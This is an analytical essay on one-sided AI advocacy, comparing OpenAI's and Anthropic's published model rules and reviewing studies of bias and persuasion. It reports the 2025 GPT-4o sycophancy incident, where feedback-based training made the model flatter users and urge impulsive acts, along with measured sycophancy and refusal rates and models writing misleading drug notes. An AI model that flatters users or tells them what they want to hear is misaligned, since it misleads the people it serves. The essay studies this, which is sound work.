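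Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, found the same tendency outside debating. In ten experiments with 3,104 people, merely giving people an incentive to advocate for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. This happened even when people could earn money for accurate beliefs, and among professional lawyers, who are trained to think they can argue for a client without coming to believe in him. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, gave law students a side to represent in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, they were predicting a better result for their side than the students on the other side predicted for it. It made no difference to remind them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy does.

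All these people had argued a side themselves, whereas a user can let the AI argue and just read, which could help her. In an experiment that Peters describes, people assessed arguments about reasoning problems, and the researchers secretly presented some of each person's own arguments as a stranger's. About half didn't notice. More than half of those rejected their own arguments, and they did so more often when the arguments were invalid. A woman who reads an AI's reasons for joining a start-up may likewise be more critical of them than of reasons she thought up herself. But she may also be less critical because they are what she hoped to read, and the debating experiments can't show which is more likely.

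They are more directly relevant to case (c), where the woman is in much the same position as a debater with 15 minutes to prepare. She has a side, an opponent and a strong wish to win, so her view may start to shift while she is rehearsing, long before she has any reason to reread the list. This may do little harm if she has signed and can't withdraw, but if she could still say no, she should probably decide before she prepares her speech.

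### Asking for the case against oneself

The user-direction criterion treats these two requests alike:

- "Give me only the reasons to take this job."
- "Give me only the reasons not to take this job."

In both cases the same woman sets the goal and the AI leaves out half of the reasons. But she has spent three weeks collecting reasons to take the job, so the first answer gives her more of what she already has, while the second gives her the opposing case she lacks and leaves her to judge between them. Whether a one-sided answer helps her inquiry depends on what she has already heard, which is not part of the criterion. An AI can sometimes infer from the conversation which side she hasn't heard, for example if she has written four paragraphs praising the founders.

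Asking for the opposing case is only a partial remedy. People tend to look for flaws in arguments they dislike, and they usually find some. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber review, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with almost identical methods and opposite results. Each side judged the study that contradicted its view to be the badly designed one. Some people become more certain of their view after reading the opposing case. In politics, this is easiest to observe among the best informed, who can think of more objections. An AI's case against the job might therefore leave the woman thinking that she has heard the strongest objections and that they are weak. Someone who always argues the opposite side also gives a distorted sample of the evidence, as Batista and Griffiths found with their number puzzle.

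She might do better to borrow the researchers' method with the unrecognized arguments. She could type in her own reasons for going, ask the AI to rewrite them as a stranger's, mix them with the reasons against, and show her everything in a week. Or she could ask for the strongest brief the AI can write on each side. Either would give her the intensity that the defender values in advocacy, along with an opposing case and the evidence from both sides, and would take the AI only a little longer.

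This considerably weakens the reply as a defense of case (a). One-sided advocacy has real advantages over lazy neutrality, but few over two-sided advocacy. In a courtroom, the alternative to a partisan lawyer may be an official who investigates neither side properly, whereas the woman can get a second brief, for the other side, by deleting the word "only" from her request, and she would need just the time to read it.

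### If every camp has its own AI

The defender can still hope that society will weigh opposing arguments even if the single user doesn't. If millions of people ask AI for the case for their own side, every side will have people asking for its case, and users who didn't face opponents in their chats will face them in public. In a debate over a proposed rent cap, for example, everyone would arrive with better arguments than they could have found alone.

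Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines how this could go wrong. The post, which Gooen labels speculative fiction, appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In his version of 2028, supporters of Donald Trump use one reasoning AI, the far left another and people in the middle a third. A few academics and hedge funds use a fourth, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Evaluations show that the fourth AI is the most accurate, but few people care, and the Trump supporters' AI has become very good at teaching its users to distrust the fourth.

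Gooen also includes opposing forces. People have their AIs bet against each other, and at first the accurate one wins a decent amount of money. The others respond partly by improving. All the AIs eventually agree on precise facts about the near future, so many short-term decisions become excellent. But the losing AIs also develop worldviews in which the bets don't count, or which are extremely hard to test. They then compete for the people who haven't yet joined a camp, because those people are the easiest to persuade. Eventually most people are locked in to one AI and defer to it more and more.

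The story is useful mainly for showing where correction might stop. If an AI tells its users that a rent cap will bring down rents within a year, that prediction can be shown to be wrong. It is harder to correct an AI that tells them the cap's critics are paid by landlords and that any bad figures are therefore suspect. The four conditions also fail in the second case, even though every camp has plenty of opponents, because there is no longer a judge all the camps trust and they don't accept one another's evidence.

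Several parts of the story are doubtful as predictions. It works only if most people choose a camp and stay there, but readers of the news app with a political slider spent only about a quarter of their time on their own side's version. People also have doctors, colleagues and relatives who use other AIs or none. Gooen himself is unsure how much of an advantage more honest AIs will have in persuading people.

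In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, groups eventually agreed as long as each agent had some chance, however small, of accepting results she didn't expect. They split permanently only when that chance fell to zero. This suggests that an AI could argue its user's side and still preserve that chance, if it reports the other side's best evidence when she asks. The chance would be lost if the AI taught her not to ask, or if she never removed a standing instruction to leave such evidence out.

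## What AI assistants do with one-sided requests

A standing instruction to leave out contrary evidence works only if the AI follows it, and providers largely decide in advance whether it will. OpenAI has published how it wants its models to behave in the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026, and Anthropic has done the same in *Claude’s constitution*, from January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that hypothetical selves can determine what people should value, wrote parts of it.

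Both companies let users have the AI write a persuasive essay with no counterarguments. They differ on whether users can instruct it to agree with them when they are wrong.

### What a user can switch off

OpenAI ranks its rules by who may change them. A few hard rules, mostly against serious harm, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults. Truthfulness and objectivity are among these, and only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI says these two "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change of factual stance visible.

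The October revision seems to have kept this arrangement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the revision with the previous version and reports that users can still explicitly override principles at this level. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The tenant who typed "Tell me I'm right" has therefore given an instruction, but the model should check the heating bills of the tenant who pasted them in and sounded irritated, because she didn't ask it to agree with her.

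Anthropic lets users change many of Claude's defaults, for example by asking for harsh feedback, but almost nothing about Claude's honesty. It doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a poem it considers mediocre.

The two documents lead to these results for typical requests:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write a persuasive essay | Allowed | Allowed |
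| Leave out caveats and counterarguments | Allowed on explicit request | Allowed if the user knows the result is one-sided |
| Give only praise | Allowed on explicit request | Claude may stress real strengths but not invent them |
| Confirm a false belief | An explicit request can override the default of truthfulness | Allowed only as an obvious performance, such as role-play |

Some of these entries are inferences from general rules, and a model may not behave as its provider intends. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

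Other providers have published guidance too. In its guidance for the Gemini app, Google prioritizes following the user's directions, within limits, and wants Gemini to withhold opinions unless the user tells it otherwise. But if someone asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Google wants Gemini to explain that it wasn't and then describe the popular claims. xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its Grok chatbot in 2025, and Constantin reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026.

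### Arguing a side without asserting it

An AI that writes "The voting age should be 16" in an essay a user requested isn't necessarily claiming that it should be. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude cover only sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude makes in its own voice. Persuasive essays, brainstorming and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying, because both sides know the text may not express Claude's own view. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* discusses these "performative assertions", and he makes a similar exception in his own strict code of honor for playing devil's advocate or another character.

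OpenAI reaches much the same result in a different way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and not lying. Under the second rule, the model was to write persuasive essays without disclaimers in most cases and avoid making things up where possible. The rule against lying was at the same level as the other two, so an explicit instruction could override it too.

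Suppose the tenant's bills show that the landlord is charging the correct amount. A model that always obeys "Tell me I'm right" will agree with her anyway, so she learns nothing from its agreement. Claude, if it behaves as Anthropic intends, won't sincerely agree with her in this case, so she does learn something when it agrees with her in others. She could still ask Claude to play a loyal friend who takes her side, and would get almost the same words. But having asked for a performance, she would be a little less likely to mistake the reply for a verdict on her heating bill.

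A request to omit evidence fits this distinction less well. A user who writes "Summarize the research on intermittent fasting, but skip the studies where it didn't work" is asking for something in the form of a report, and reports normally consist of sincere assertions. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis. The summary won't mislead the user when she first reads it, because she asked for the omission, but it may mislead her six months later if she has forgotten, or a friend she forwards it to. A title such as "Studies in which intermittent fasting worked" would solve most of this problem without adding studies she didn't want.

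### Looking past the typed words

OpenAI used to emphasize customization more. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that users and developers could "fully customize model behavior within boundaries set by platform-level rules". In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gave more weight to people's intentions, because models increasingly have to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

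The new Spec addresses the dilemma that the reply from reflective aims faced. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model fails people if it follows instructions only literally or seeks their immediate approval, but that it undermines their agency and risks paternalism if it privately decides what they "really" want. As a compromise, OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more slowly. The model may raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

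OpenAI's example of someone who might regret sending an angry email is fairly easy, since a warning takes one sentence and most people have regretted such an email. The woman with the job offer is a harder case because sensible people could disagree about whether she needs a warning. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

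He also reports that the model should check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. For the woman in case (a), who is still deciding, this suggests asking a short question and then giving her the list if she still wants it. She shouldn't have to justify her request to get it. In an example from March 2026, OpenAI describes a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply provides the plan, without insisting, as a bad reply does, that the user first justify the idea ethically.

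Anthropic gives more weight to the user's long-term interests. It wants Claude to care about people's wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, without flattering or lecturing them. It judges whether someone relies on Claude too much by whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but the answer changes if they have said they want to improve. The woman in case (a) hasn't stated her reflective aim, so Claude would have to ask about it or infer it, and inferring it is difficult.

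### How closely the companies follow the criterion

OpenAI's rules come closer to the user-direction criterion, drawing nearly the same distinction. They allow a slanted answer when someone explicitly asks for it, but not when the model only guesses that the user would enjoy it.

Developers, the companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, can also tell the model to take a perspective, and their instructions generally outrank the user's. If a recruitment firm builds a career adviser and tells it to emphasize the advantages of changing jobs, the woman could get a one-sided answer without having asked for one. OpenAI's promise not to compromise objectivity through system messages covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. The recruitment firm's adviser would fail the criterion even if it complied with every rule in the Spec. Anthropic likewise lets developers adjust Claude's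 behavior, but doesn't let them turn it against the interests of its users.

Anthropic departs further from the criterion in the other direction, because it limits even what the user can order. Claude will write an essay using the topic, side and evidence she chooses, but she can't choose what Claude sincerely tells her is true. This narrow limit leaves the woman in case (a) almost as exposed as OpenAI's rules do, since a list of real advantages needs no false statements. Under either company's rules, the model could protect her only by asking her a question or labeling the list, and in both documents that depends on the model's judgment.

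### Agreement nobody ordered

Users can make an AI more agreeable without instructing it to agree, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

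OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

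Some expert testers warned OpenAI before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, decided within days that this had been a mistake, and began restoring the old version on April 28.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not direction by users, though a defender of the user-direction criterion might count them as such. Someone who approves of a kind reply about her breakup has rated only that reply and hasn't asked for a model that will encourage a stranger to quit his medication. OpenAI decided to turn such ratings into a goal for everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week and conceded that no single default could suit them all. The criterion therefore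 classifies this case correctly, since the provider set the goal, though it didn't intend the model to behave this way.

Unrequested agreement was still common in some kinds of conversation a year later. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

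### Tests in which someone asks for one side

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of its rules as possible, with a few examples each. The company reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. An overall score can't show whether a model complies when a user asks for only one side.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with the two prompts in each pair taking opposite sides. Many asked for a one-sided argument, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic or a Republican policy. An AI grader then checked whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it mentioned opposing views, and whether it refused.

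Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 5% of requests to argue one side, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%. The prompts generally didn't forbid counterarguments, and Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model in the comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28%. Both models treated the two sides about equally in roughly 95% of prompt pairs. Both are more than a year old.

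Models have also complied with requests for plainly illogical arguments. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues told five models that a brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take the generic version instead. The models had enough knowledge to recognize that the two were the same drug, but the three OpenAI models tested complied every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and asked them to recall the medical facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

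That remedy changed what the models wrote, not what any reader believed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better without the reminder. The models were also asked to write a note to other people, who wouldn't have known that someone had asked for it. The woman's list is different because she asked for it and will read it herself.

### Labels, opposing cases and questions

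The mildest remedy is a label such as "This list leaves out the reasons against." A related experiment suggests that such a label may have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

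A label warning that a response is one-sided could work better than those labels, which only named the author. But Brenner's students had that kind of warning and still corrected too little, and even Chandra's informed users could go wrong.

A more precise label, one that gives the number of facts left out, might help more. Suppose an AI considers nine facts of the kind used in the earlier calculations, and five favor the claim. A reader who starts out undecided and takes the five at face value will be 88% confident. If she learns from the label that the AI left out four facts of similar strength, and fully accounts for this, she will be only 60% confident. Real considerations are harder to count, since an AI could present boredom at work as one reason or split it into three. A model that invented the number would do more harm than one that left it out.

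The second remedy is to offer or add the opposing case. In the standing instructions it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic told the model to end persuasive pieces on contested issues with opposing views or factual disputes, even if it agreed with the piece. Leung and Urminsky's participants didn't mind balanced answers, but they hadn't forbidden opposing views. Someone who had forbidden them might read the addition, skip it or switch to another chatbot. An offer would annoy fewer people than an addition, but those who most need the opposing case may be the least likely to accept the offer.

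The third remedy, asking the user's purpose, has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's new rule on checking with users is a principle with no data attached, and none of the experiments above tested asking. A useful trial would give one group the list immediately, ask a second group "Are you still deciding?" before giving them the list, and ask a third group the same question afterward. Researchers would need to record how many people answered truthfully, how many then accepted a balanced answer, and how many gave up on the chatbot. They could also ask people who said they had decided whether any argument could still change their minds, which would help identify those who were fooling themselves.

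### Three replies to the same request

In these replies to "give me only the reasons this is right", the AI uses the remedies sparingly. In each, it has asked the woman once whether she is still deciding and accepted her answer. None requires the AI to say anything insincere.

In case (a), she is still deciding:

> I could write a list like this for almost any job, so it won't tell you much about whether to take this one. I'd suggest looking at the best reasons on both sides. If you'd still like only the reasons in favor, they are that you'd own part of the company, you'd probably learn faster, you're bored where you are, and the founders have done this before. I've left out the reasons against, and it may help to ask yourself before Friday whether you'd expect them to be weaker or stronger than these.

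The last sentence uses the question that helped Brenner's students. It prompts her to think about the other side without adding a reason against the job, so it is consistent with the word "only".

In case (b), she signed last week and can't sleep:

> You don't have to decide anything tonight. You told me you were bored, wanted to learn faster, and liked the founders' record and the chance to own part of what you build. Those are still good reasons. Anything else can wait until you've slept.

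The AI reminds her of reasons she already had and leaves the risks for a time when she can do something about them. It doesn't assure her that the job will work out, because it doesn't know that.

In case (c), she has to persuade her husband:

> You could tell him that you've stopped learning in your current job, that the new one would give you broader experience, and that the founders have a good track record. The equity could end up valuable or worthless, so I wouldn't base your case on it. He'll probably ask how you'd pay the mortgage if the company failed. Do you want help preparing an answer?

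The warning about the equity in this reply makes her brief stronger, since her husband is likely to raise the point himself. It also keeps her from giving him a false idea of what the shares are worth, which matters because he hasn't agreed to rely on a one-sided case, even though she can choose to read one.
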